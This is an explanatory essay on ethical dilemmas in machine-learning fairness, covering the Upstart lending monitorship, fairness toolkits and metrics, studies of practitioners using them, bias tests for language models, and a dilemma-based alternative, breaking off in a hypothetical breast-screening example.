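# Ethical dilemmas in machine learning: published collections, debiasing toolkits and discussion tools, and whether they change practitioners' reasoning

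## What are ethical dilemmas in machine learning, and what are the tools meant to do about them?

In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past examples and applies them to new cases. For example, it might use records of old loans to assess a new applicant. The practitioners who design, build, test and manage these systems make many choices that affect other people. Some are ethical dilemmas, where each option gives up something there is good moral reason to protect. Since the late 2010s, researchers, companies and public bodies have published materials to help practitioners with these dilemmas, including collections of written dilemmas, software that measures and reduces bias, card games, role-plays and checklists.

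### A lending model with two defensible versions

Upstart, an American lending platform, uses machine learning to decide who gets a personal loan from its partner banks and at what price. Its models use unusual data, including where an applicant went to college. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that this made loans more expensive for people who had attended colleges serving minority students. Upstart disputed the finding, but that December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that the law firm Relman Colfax would test its model as a neutral monitor. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports.

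The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the firm's threshold for investigating a gap. It then searched for other versions of the model by dropping some input variables and changing the training settings. One version narrowed the gap but made slightly larger errors, by up to 4.8 points on Upstart's own measure, whose details are confidential.

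Relman Colfax, the monitor, and Upstart disagreed about how much accuracy a fairer model could lose and still be acceptable. For its September 2022 report, Relman Colfax tested the existing model on five slices of data and calculated that its average error on fresh slices had a 68% chance of landing within 10 points of the first result. The firm reasoned that a company that releases such a model has already accepted performance anywhere in that range, so a fairer model inside the range should count as good enough. Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly on the same slices. Two models tend to do well or badly on the same data, so a direct comparison can detect a small, consistent gap that would fall within the monitor's range. Upstart also had a commercial reason to care about small gaps, because the banks and investors who fund its loans can take their money elsewhere.

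Upstart's method is better for establishing that a difference exists, but the monitor was asking whether the difference matters. It warned that a lender who insists on exact equality will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model. The talks ended in March 2024 without agreement, and Relman Colfax conceded that the question has no single "right" answer.

The two sides were arguing about finished models, but decisions at every earlier stage of the project had shaped the choice between them. The first stage is framing the problem, which means deciding what to predict and what counts as a good prediction. Upstart's error measure combined the risk that a borrower defaults with the risk that a borrower repays early. The monitor found that a fairer candidate model was essentially indistinguishable from the original when judged on default alone, so part of the conflict came from how the problem was framed.

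Practitioners then collect past examples and label each one with the outcome the model should predict. For a loan, the outcome is repayment, which Upstart knew only for people it had approved and who had taken the money. The data therefore left out good borrowers whom an earlier model had wrongly turned away. Neither version of the model could correct those mistakes, and tests on the same data could not count them.

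In training, practitioners fit the model to the data, choosing the variables, the settings and the quantity to optimise. A model optimised for one error measure will usually score better on that measure than a fairer one. In testing, practitioners check the model on data they held back. Relman Colfax ran one such test on a simplified pair of models and found the fairer one 8.9 points worse on loans from the same years as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. The firm interpreted this cautiously because it had used later data to choose which variables to drop. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that small differences found during development will hold for new borrowers.

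After a model is released, the economy shifts, partner banks apply their own criteria, and the company keeps changing the model. Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished its analysis, so the monitor could not usefully recommend the candidate model it had found and instead recommended a procedure for future versions.

Most of these choices don't look like ethical ones to the person making them. In *Getting into the engine room*, Rochel and Evéquoz (2020) followed the stages of a standard industry process for data projects and argued that preparing data, choosing algorithms and fine-tuning them all involve ethical questions. In their view, any choice between options raises such a question, because somebody may ask the engineer for reasons, and those reasons rest on values even when the engineer thought the choice was purely technical.

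### Dilemmas, tensions, trade-offs and plain wrongs

People often call any hard choice about values a "dilemma". This loose usage does harm because it makes it harder to tell which conflicts need discussion, which need engineering and which need a refusal.

A value tension is the broadest of these ideas. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) define a tension as any conflict between important values or goals where it appears necessary to give up one to realise the other. The definition includes conflicts where that sacrifice may turn out to be unnecessary. For example, when Google DeepMind worked with the Royal Free Hospital in London on earlier diagnosis of acute kidney injury, the aim of better diagnosis conflicted with the privacy of patients' records. Better technical protection or better rules for sharing data might serve both aims,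 but nobody can know how far without trying them.

A trade-off is an exchange in which a team gives up a certain amount of one value for a certain amount of another. Accepting 4.8 points of error for a narrower approval gap would be a trade-off. A team that wants to release its system now may have to make a trade-off even if later research removes the tension behind it.

In a dilemma, every available option compromises at least one of two values. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* gives the classical example of Antigone, who cannot both bury her brother and obey the king. It distinguishes true dilemmas like hers, where the values themselves conflict, from "dilemmas in practice", which come from the limits of present technology, time and money, and from false dilemmas, where people have overlooked another option.

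Lending presents something close to a true dilemma. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online platform whose model, as the law requires, did not use race or gender. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and loans to men earned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. The researchers traced the gaps partly to the model underestimating risk for Black borrowers and overestimating it for women.

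Adding race and gender to the model corrects these errors. It would also cut approvals by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and raise them by 1.5 points for women, and American law forbids it. Ignoring race and gender is one idea of fairness and charging people of equal risk the same price is another, but this lender could not do both with the data it had. The researchers inferred race and gender from names and other data, and they had to rebuild the risk model because the lender withheld its own scores, so the results should be read with caution. They also allow that further information about borrowers might close the gap, though nobody knows what it would be. Whether this case is a dilemma or a tension therefore depends on whether engineers can find that information.

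A plain wrong differs from a dilemma because no legitimate value supports committing it. Massachusetts regulators alleged that a student lender had never tested its models for discriminatory effects and had sent rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the decision, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations*. The case ended in a settlement, so these remain allegations. If they are true, the lender faced no dilemma, because there is no good moral reason to give a person a false explanation. A practitioner whose manager asks for one should refuse.

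For true dilemmas, the Nuffield Foundation report recommends public deliberation that includes the people affected. It warns against leaving the answer to cost-benefit analysis, because putting numbers on values can hide contested judgements. For a dilemma in practice, a team can release the system now and accept a trade-off, or hold it back and fund research. Mistaking one kind of problem for another does harm in every case. A company that announces a privacy dilemma without looking for a design that avoids it skips engineering work it should have done. A team that waits for a technical fix to a true dilemma leaves the decision to whoever sets the defaults. Holding a seminar on whether to do something plainly wrong makes it look like a respectable option.

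Sorting real dilemmas from false ones is also harder than the definitions suggest. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) notes that many different models can perform equally well on the same task. If one of them disadvantages a group, an equally good and less discriminatory one probably exists, and the dilemma between accuracy and fairness is false. Relman Colfax reported that in its experience fairer alternatives commonly do lose some accuracy. The two positions are closer than they look, because the difference depends on what "equally well" means. Upstart had a fairer model that performed as well as the old one under the monitor's 10-point range, but it might have had none under its own stricter comparison.

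Practitioners also can't count on the law to settle the choice for them. The monitor's procedure came from the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group and a less discriminatory practice would serve the same business need. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped that doctrine from its enforcement of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date. The rule weakens a lender's legal reason to look for a fairer model but leaves the moral reason unchanged.

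### Why principles were not enough

The first public response to such problems was to write principles. Several thousand people signed the Asilomar AI Principles in 2017. That year the Association for Computing Machinery, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence and the engineering body IEEE also published their own lists, and the Montréal Declaration set out another. The Partnership on AI, a committee of the UK House of Lords and Google followed in 2018. Whittlestone and colleagues found wide agreement among the lists that AI should serve the common good, harm nobody, and respect fairness, privacy and autonomy.

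They also explained why an engineer could do so little with the principles. Almost anyone can endorse "the benefit of humanity", because the phrase commits them to almost nothing. People who agree on the word "fairness" disagree about what it requires. Principles also conflict with each other. The Lords committee declared it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions, but some diagnostic systems that outperform doctors cannot do this. The Montréal Declaration states that its principles should be interpreted so that they do not conflict, but the Nuffield Foundation report points out that nobody knows how to do that in practice. Medical ethics had already faced this problem, and the best-known defenders of its four principles accepted that principles guide action only with an account of how to apply them to particular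 cases and balance them when they conflict. Without such an account, an Upstart engineer who believes in fairness still does not know what to do about 4.8 points of error.

So attention moved from principles to tools. Morley and colleagues reviewed the tools available in 2019, and Rochel and Evéquoz concluded from that review that engineers still lacked recommendations concrete enough to carry out. Many of the tools helped explain the outputs of trained models, but few dealt with a system's effects on people after release. A good number came with so little instruction that only skilled users could apply them.

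### Four kinds of material, and what each is supposed to change

The materials fall into four kinds, all based on a usually unstated theory of how they can change software. In this theory, a practitioner notices that a choice has an ethical side, understands who would lose what under each option, makes a reasoned decision, and builds the finished system accordingly. Each kind addresses different steps.

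| Material | What it contains | What it is supposed to change | What it could do in a case like Upstart's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma collections | Published dilemmas or short cases for discussion | Noticing and understanding | Help a team at another lender recognise the same choice in its own work |
| Debiasing toolkits | Software that computes fairness metrics, numbers that compare a model's results between groups, and offers ways to reduce the differences | Understanding and the finished system | Measure the approval gap and produce candidate models with a smaller one |
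| Discussion tools | Cards, games, role-plays, drills and worksheets | Understanding and deciding | Have someone argue for the rejected applicant, and someone else for the investor, before the team fixes its tolerance for error |
| Written prompts | Checklists, codes of conduct and datasheets, which record where a dataset came from and what it suits | Noticing and deciding | Make someone write down that the data leave out everyone the lender rejected |

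Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next, which matters for judging any claim that a tool works. At Upstart, an outside group noticed the dilemma, and more than three years of expert testing gave the company a far better understanding of its choice than any card deck could. The company adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including the 90% threshold and improved testing before every model update. But it kept its own standard for how much accuracy to give up, which was the decision that mattered most to the monitor. It also planned to reserve its newest debiasing method mainly for approval ratios below 80%, citing operating costs. A study that measured only what Upstart's staff had noticed or understood would have recorded a success and missed the impasse over accuracy.

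Some well-known sets of dilemmas are meant to survey the public or test how language models answer moral questions, rather than to help practitioners with choices at work. The Moral Machine, for example, is an online survey that asked the public whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

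## What does debiasing software compute, and which choices does it leave to people?

Since 2018, companies and universities have released free software that helps any team with suitable data measure the gaps between groups and look for a model with smaller ones, as Relman Colfax did for Upstart. Practitioners call these packages fairness toolkits or debiasing toolkits, though the second name overstates what they can do. In *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) describe the package they maintain and write that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system, because unfairness has many sources and some of them are social. They add that the right response is sometimes to argue against releasing the system.

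### Four packages and what goes into them

IBM researchers released AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, in 2018. The user supplies a table with one row per person and marks the outcome column, the favourable outcome, the column for a protected attribute such as sex or race, and the historically advantaged group. The first version computed more than 71 fairness metrics and offered nine correction methods (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018, *AI Fairness 360*). Each correction produces a new table with altered inputs, labels or predictions, so the user can run the same metrics before and after. The open-source foundation LF AI (2020) later accepted AIF360 as a project. Development has since slowed. The last release in piwheels' *aif360* log dates from April 2024, and the software distributor Cloudsmith still listed that version as current two years later.

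Fairlearn began at Microsoft in May 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. In its simplest use, it takes the true outcomes, the model's predictions and each person's group, then calculates a measure the user chooses, such as an error rate, for each group. It can also plot several models on a chart of performance against a fairness metric. Fairlearn has fewer correction methods than AIF360 but is better maintained. Its latest version came out in June 2026, according to piwheels' *fairlearn*. The release notes from Fairlearn for the previous version list a new correction method, which researchers had first published in 2013.

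Google's What-If Tool is for people who would rather not write code. Given a trained model and a dataset, it produces an interactive display. According to Google Research's *The What-If Tool*, users can see how changing one person's data would alter the prediction, or whether the model performs differently for different groups. One demonstration from Google PAIR, the team behind the tool, uses a model that imitates COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The version for notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code, dates from October 2021, according to DepScope's *witwidget*.

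Researchers at the University of Chicago made Aequitas for policy makers as well as data scientists. Users can run it as a Python library or upload a table of results to a website to get a report on how several metrics differ between groups. It also has a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads the user to a suitable metric. Bellamy and colleagues noted in 2018 that its licence did not allow commercial use. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (Mim, 2025) cites a review of research from 2017 to 2022 that found Aequitas was widely used. Mim also found 62 fairness projects on GitHub, only 20 of which had active maintainers.

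### Four ways for two groups to be equal

Suppose a lender's model flags applicants it predicts will default, and the lender refuses everyone it flags. Two groups of 100 people each apply. In the first group, 50 people would default if they got a loan, and in the second, 20 would. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and would default (true positives, TP) | 40 | 16 |
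| Flagged, but would have repaid (false positives, FP) | 10 | 4 |
| Approved, and defaults (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 4 |
| Approved, and repays (true negatives, TN) | 40 | 76 |

A real lender, such as Upstart, could not fill in the first two rows. But anyone with the full table can check the four most common definitions of fairness, each of which requires a particular rate to be the same in both groups.

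| Definition | Rate that must be equal | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of people flagged: (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 20% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate: TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| Equalised odds | True positive rate, and also false positive rate: FP / (FP + TN) | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% |
| Predictive parity | Precision, the share of flags that are right: TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

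The model meets equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other two. It catches the same share of future defaulters in each group, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But a borrower who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in the first group as in the second.

Whether the model passes also depends on which outcome counts as positive, a choice that is easy to miss. The table uses "will default". AIF360 has the user mark the favourable outcome, which for a loan applicant is getting the loan. Equal opportunity then compares the share of good borrowers approved in each group, and the same model with the same errors fails because the lender approves 80% of them in the first group and 95% in the second.

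Summary numbers can further obscure gaps between groups. AIF360's "average odds difference" is the mean of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. Here one gap is zero and the other is 15 points, so the average is 7.5 points. If one gap were 15 points in one group's favour and the other 15 points against it, the average would be zero.

### Why the lender cannot have all of them

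The gap in false positive rates follows algebraically from the base rates. In the derivation, p is a group's base rate, TPR is its true positive rate, FPR is its false positive rate, and PPV is its precision, also called positive predictive value.

In a group of N people, p × N would default, and the model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them. If a share PPV of all flags is right, then every right flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. At 80% precision that is one wrong flag for every four right ones. The number of wrong flags is therefore TPR × p × N × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p) × N people who would have repaid gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

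FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

This is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for the second. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole difference comes from p/(1 − p). The first group has more defaulters to catch, which leads to more wrong flags, and those flags fall on fewer good borrowers.

Now suppose the lender wants to cut the first group's false positive rate to 5% while keeping precision at 80%. The formula becomes 0.05 = 1 × 0.25 × TPR, so the true positive rate must fall to 20%. The model would find 10 of the group's 50 future defaulters instead of 40. On average, the lender would approve 7.5 more people who would repay and 30 more who would default.

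The lender could instead equalise the rates by treating the second group worse. If it raised that group's false positive rate to 20% and still caught 16 of its 20 defaulters, it would satisfy equalised odds. But it would refuse 16 good borrowers in that group instead of four, without helping anyone in the first group, and only half the people it flagged in the second group would be defaulters.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017 in a study of tools that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores, which give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. A risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. First, about 30% of the people who score 30% in each group should turn out to have the outcome, and the same should hold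 for other scores. Second, people who have the outcome should get the same average score in both groups. Third, people who do not have the outcome should also get the same average score in both groups.

The COMPAS risk score had already set off an argument of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, which sold the score, answered that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Bellamy and colleagues describe this as a dispute about which fairness metric is right. Because the two groups had different base rates of reoffending in the data, no adjustment to the score could have satisfied both sides.

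The algebra shows which combinations of rates are possible, but people have to choose among them. In the lending example, someone has to decide how many extra defaults to accept to avoid refusing one borrower who would have repaid. The answer depends partly on who is harmed, since a default costs the lender money and can also ruin the borrower's credit.

Somebody also has to decide whether to take the base rates as given. The first group may default more often because earlier lenders charged its members more, and the model would then pass on the effects of that treatment. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people who work on fairness in American lending, and one lawyer described an institution that takes the base rates as given. It compares a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and rates the model as low risk if it does not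 make the gap worse. The model above would probably pass this test.

Better data can partly solve this problem. If the lender learned enough about the first group to catch the same 40 defaulters with only 2.5 wrong flags, the false positive rates would match at 5%. Precision in that group would rise to 94%, so predictive parity would fail, but no one in the group would be worse off than before. This improvement takes research time and money, and no correction method can produce it from the existing columns.

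### Correcting a model before, during and after training

Toolkits classify their correction methods by whether they act before, during or after the model is trained. Fairlearn has at least one of each kind, and all of its methods require data on which group each person belongs to.

Its Correlation Remover adjusts the data before training. Suppose the first group earns $40,000 on average and the second, of the same size, earns $50,000. The program fits a straight line that predicts income from group membership and subtracts the part of each income that the line explains. In effect, it adds $5,000 to every income in the first group and subtracts $5,000 from every income in the second, so that both average $45,000. The lender then trains its usual model on the adjusted figures. The method removes only straight-line relationships. If incomes are more spread out in one group, that difference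 remains, and a flexible model may still use it to tell the groups apart.

Fairlearn's Exponentiated Gradient method corrects a model during training. The user picks a fairness constraint and a limit, for instance that false positive rates may differ between groups by at most 2 points. The program trains an ordinary model and checks the gap. If the model wrongly flags too many good borrowers in the first group, the program gives their rows more weight and trains again, so that mistakes about them count for more. After many rounds, it combines the trained models into a system that picks one at random for each prediction, so two applicants with identical data can get different answers.

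The Threshold Optimizer changes how the lender uses the trained model's scores, without changing the model. Most models produce a probability, and the lender refuses anyone above a cut-off. The program searches for a separate cut-off for each group that meets the chosen constraint with the smallest loss in performance. In the example, it could raise the first group's cut-off until only 5% of good borrowers were above it. The applicants still flagged would be those the model rates riskiest, so precision would probably rise and the lender would catch more than 10 defaulters, though fewer than 40. The method is quick because the model doesn't need retraining. It is also the most openly unequal of the three, since two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their group.

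A program that only has to close a gap between groups may do so by making one group worse off, as when the lender refused 16 good borrowers to make the rates equal. In April 2024, Oracle changed the correction method in its fairness library to avoid such solutions, according to its *Release Notes*.

American lenders make little use of debiasing software. The law forbids them to decide on the basis of race, and Black and colleagues found that many firms read this as barring race from model development altogether. The researchers disagree with that reading but found that it shapes what firms do. For most of the people they interviewed, the main correction was "drop-one" analysis, in which a firm removes one input, retrains the model, checks whether the gap shrinks, and repeats with the next input. Several said the method no longer works for complex models.

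A few firms build thousands of candidate models with different settings, then pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best. They use demographic data only to compare finished models. Another firm gives its developers an automatic bias estimate but limits how often they can run it, because someone who ran it 150 times could infer the demographic information it is supposed to hide. The interviews took place before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its rule, so the lenders still expected regulators to ask about such gaps.

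### What happened when people used the software

The best-known studies of people using these toolkits date from 2021 and 2022. In 2021, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits and interviewed and surveyed practitioners about them. Practitioners found the toolkits hard to learn and hard to fit into their existing work, and the toolkits covered only a small part of a project. In their study, AIF360 and Fairlearn were among the most useful and best documented.

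In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario and asked them to make critical decisions using fairness toolkits. The toolkits strongly affected participants' decisions, but that doesn't mean the decisions improved. Because the researchers had prepared the results in advance, the study shows how people respond to a toolkit's output but provides little evidence about whether they could have produced it themselves.

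In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed practitioners who had met fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit. The researchers gave them data on about 650 pupils in Portuguese secondary schools and asked them to build a model to help teachers decide who needed extra tutoring. Participants then explored AIF360 and Fairlearn for about half an hour and tried to apply one of them while thinking aloud. Forty-one people answered the recruitment message and eleven completed the study.

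Nine of the eleven treated sex as a sensitive attribute, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring columns that held sensitive attributes. None of the seven considered that other columns might act as proxies for them. Deleting an attribute can also make a model misjudge some groups, as in Coots and colleagues' lending audit.

The toolkits also led some participants to change what they were predicting. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a pupil's grade, but five of them switched to yes-or-no predictions when they saw that both toolkits supported these better. Teachers can use predicted grades to rank pupils by need, whereas a yes-or-no model requires someone to choose a cutoff for need. The five participants took on that choice because the example code used yes-or-no predictions. Only two people in the study objected to changing a problem to suit a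 toolkit.

Most participants copied their code from the tutorials. Only one tried to think through what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply. Copying examples is normal with new software and usually does little harm, but these examples come with a fairness metric already chosen, so whoever wrote the tutorial has made that value choice for everyone who pastes the code.

We can't infer how common these habits are from eleven people using unfamiliar software under time pressure. Deng and colleagues' survey suggests that the time pressure, at least, was realistic, since 14 of the 24 people who answered the question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem at work.

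*Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), an interview study, found a link between tool availability and how practitioners test for fairness, but warns against generalising from its results. The link fits with Deng's study, in which participants did what the tools made easy.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether people without technical training can understand fairness metrics. They built a dashboard for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers, and filled it with 10,000 invented candidates and some deliberate biases. The dashboard shows four metrics and adds them into an overall fairness score, with weights the user sets on sliders. Thirty-five human resources employees and 35 job seekers tried it for about 15 minutes.

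Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the group that the system treated worst, but the median result on a test of how the metrics and the overall score worked was only 40% before the tasks and 43% after. Better understanding did not predict who found the right group, but more time on the task did. The researchers argue that users can name the group without knowing what the score means because the dashboard shows which group has the worst score.

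Participants who already knew something about fairness metrics were much more confident that they understood the dashboard than the other participants were, but their test results were only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance. The participants were not practitioners, and they had one short session with no consequences. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about letting confident people set the weights.

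Specialists can misread the metrics too. The paper defines its "impact ratio" as one group's rate of suggestions divided by that of the most favoured group, so a high ratio is a good sign. But its discussion section gives the belief that a high ratio means fairness as an example of a misunderstanding.

For the lenders in Black and colleagues' study, the hardest choice after measurement was how much performance a fairer model could lose. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on this. Firms nearly always settled it case by case, and the business side made the final decision. Some accepted no loss at all. One outside consultant found refusing any loss inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% over time before they retrain it.

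### Text generators and agents

The metrics above need a table that records each person's group, the model's answer for that person from a short list, and the answer later found to be correct. One of the possible answers must also be better to receive. Deng and colleagues point out that IBM itself recommends AIF360 only for allocating resources or assessing risk where the protected attributes are well defined. Mim found in a survey that most fairness tools target traditional models that sort people into categories, and calls for tools that also cover newer models such as GPT.

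A team checking a language model that writes job references can't count favourable answers, because one letter may be warmer and another more specific. No later event shows which letter was right, so the team can't calculate a false positive rate. The relevant group could be that of the person described in the letter or of the person who requested it. The model may also write a different letter in response to the same request. Other people will use the same model to write code and answer medical questions, and those tasks have different base rates or none.

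AI agents add another difficulty because they carry out tasks in many steps. A recruiting agent might search for candidates, read some profiles in full, write to a few people and arrange interviews. Someone who never appeared in the search results has no row in the table. A team that compared only the final interview decisions could therefore find perfect parity even if the agent had filtered candidates unfairly at an earlier step. To catch this, the team would have to record who dropped out at each step.

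The older metrics still work when a language model's output is a yes or a no. If a company uses a language model to screen loan applications, it can log the decisions and compute the same rates as for any other model. For open-ended text, researchers and companies have developed other tests.

In March 2025 Oracle added metrics to its library that measure whether a language model is more toxic when it writes about one group of people than about another. If a model produced abusive text in 30 of 1,000 passages about one religion and 10 of 1,000 about another, the gap would be 2 percentage points. Someone still has to choose the groups, the prompts and the definition of abuse. A second model usually scores the text, and it may be biased too. One demonstration of Google's What-If Tool, for example, compares a toxicity detector with another trained on more balanced data. A gap of zero can also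 mislead, because a model could be equally abusive about every group.

Another kind of test uses questions that the model should decline to answer. In BBQ, a test that Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2022, a short story mentions two people, such as a grandfather and his grandson, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using a phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the story. The test counts how often a model guesses and how often its guesses follow the stereotype. Each question has a right answer, which makes scoring easy, but a model can do well on the test and still write weaker references for one group.

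A third method changes only one detail of a case at a time. In 2023 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 70 decision scenarios, including loan applications, and varied only the age, gender and race of the person described. Claude 2, now long out of date, sometimes favoured and sometimes disfavoured the groups they compared. The method needs neither base rates nor true outcomes, so a team could use it on references or on an agent's whole task, provided it repeats each version often enough to separate a real difference from random variation. It tests only whether the model treats two otherwise identical people alike. The model in the lending example could pass that test completely, because it might never use anyone's group, and still refuse good borrowers in the first group four times as often.

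## Why did some researchers propose dilemmas in place of fairness formulas?

Before anyone can compute a fairness metric, someone has to decide which groups to compare, which outcome counts as good and whether to build the system at all. Much research on fairness starts after those decisions. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) reviewed 45 papers in software engineering and found that formal and statistical metrics accounted for about half of them. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reports from discussions with researchers that some computer scientists think their field should define fairness only in mathematics, with definitions that apply everywhere. It responds that the problem comes from discrimination in society, so nobody can claim to have solved it without examining that discrimination.

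In *A toolkit of dilemmas*, Domínguez Hernández and Galanos (2023) instead offer three dilemmas for practitioners to discuss. The "toolkit" contains no software. They presented the four-page paper in Hong Kong in November 2022. Domínguez Hernández worked in computer science at the University of Bristol, and Galanos worked at the University of Edinburgh in science and technology studies, where researchers study how money, institutions and habits shape what scientists and engineers produce, often by watching them work.

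The two researchers claim that formulas can't settle cases where definitions of fairness conflict or people disagree about the right outcome. They attribute this to poor knowledge of real conditions and developers' inexperience with the places their systems affect. This explanation is only partly right. Local knowledge can help people decide which fairness metric to give up, but it can't remove the conflict between metrics, which follows from unequal base rates.

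### What disappears when a social setting becomes a table

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) gives the fuller argument, and the toolkit paper builds on it. Computer scientists learn early to use abstraction, which means describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. This lets them reuse the same code for loans, hiring and criminal justice. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to the whole court or employer, of which the software is one part, and they name five "traps" that people fall into when they forget this.

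The framing trap is leaving out people whose decisions affect the result. Suppose a tool recommends detaining defendants at the same rate in two groups, 20 of every 100. If judges follow every such recommendation in one group but only half of them in the other, the court detains 20 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 10 of every 100 in the second.

The portability trap is the mistake of moving a solution to a setting where its assumptions fail. A definition of fairness that suits hiring may not suit a court, and courts in two districts may need different definitions.

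In the formalism trap, developers treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness. Choosing between conflicting definitions requires weighing how each kind of error affects people. When software screens job applications, a wrong rejection ends someone's chance at the job, while a wrong acceptance leads to an unnecessary interview. In court, a false positive can keep someone in jail. Some parts of fairness also don't show up in a table of outcomes. An employer who fires a worker because of race breaks the law, but could lawfully fire the same worker for another reason, and the table would look the same. Disparate impact doctrine in American employment law includes a guideline that compares groups' selection rates against an 80% threshold. Falling below the threshold only starts an inquiry into business need and less discriminatory alternatives, and software that checks only the threshold omits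 that inquiry.

The ripple effect trap is ignoring how a new tool changes people's behaviour. The sociologist Steve Barley studied two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners. Radiologists and technicians were already competing for authority, and they began to fight over who would run the scanner and interpret its images. In courts, a score that predicts dangerousness may lead judges to give less weight to other aims of punishment, such as rehabilitation.

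The solutionism trap is starting from the technology without asking whether to build it. Selbst and colleagues suggest that designers ask this question first, then work back through the other traps.

They worry that developers will declare a system fair because it contains a mathematical definition of fairness, and stop looking at what it does. They don't reject mathematics, and two of the five, Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had helped turn the 80% guideline into a formal measure of bias.

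### Three dilemmas and their costs

Domínguez Hernández and Galanos turn this kind of criticism into three choices and list the advantages and costs of each option.

| Dilemma | Option | What it offers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Start from available data | A stable way of working | Old records shape the problem and can prolong old injustices |
| Opportunity | Start from a problem | A system that meets a real need, or a solution without technology | Suitable data may not exist or may be too expensive |
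| Scale | Build for general use | Lower cost, and better recommendations from varied data | Harm to marginalised groups, neglect of local needs, results that are harder to explain |
| Scale | Build for one context | Attention to particular needs | Little funding, extra work for the people consulted, limited use elsewhere |
| Epistemic | Trust measurement | Precise, useful metrics | Misleading scores, and people who obey because the "computer said so" |
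| Epistemic | Question its premises | Awareness of power, and warnings about harmful generalisations | Vague advice that fast-moving projects can't use |

Their main example of the opportunity dilemma is old databases that record everyone as male or female. Using these to automate decisions can harm transgender and nonbinary people. For instance, a body scanner that compares everyone with a typical man or a typical woman may flag a transgender person's body as abnormal. Developers could instead collect new data based on what these people need, but they would have to find the money and persuade whoever controls it. Dataset labels also deserve suspicion, because the people who write them often work under deadlines, know little about the lives of the people described, and put more effort into tidy categories than into accuracy.

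The scale dilemma is between the view that more data reduces bias and the view that small, local projects serve neglected groups better. Local projects also have risks. A company can consult a community just for show, and the consultation can burden the people it is meant to help. A dataset that is too specific also defeats the purpose of a model, which is to generalize to new cases.

The epistemic dilemma is about how far to trust numbers. Domínguez Hernández and Galanos call pure objectivism naive, because social and political conditions shape every dataset. They object almost as strongly to the opposite view, because endless criticism can stall useful work and opponents of science can exploit it.

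### One breast-screening project

The toolkit paper mentions breast screening only in passing, but an invented screening project can show how the questions work. A regional health service has 300,000 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), each with the patient's later diagnosis and sex, recorded as F or M. The service wants a model that flags suspicious images for a radiologist.

If the team starts from the archive, its task is immediately set as predicting the diagnosis from the image. But the service has invited only people recorded as female. A transgender man recorded as male may still have breast tissue, and he never appears in the data. A transgender woman who takes oestrogen, which makes breast tissue grow, may appear as F or not at all. The team can't calculate the model's error rate for either group, because the sex column doesn't identify them.

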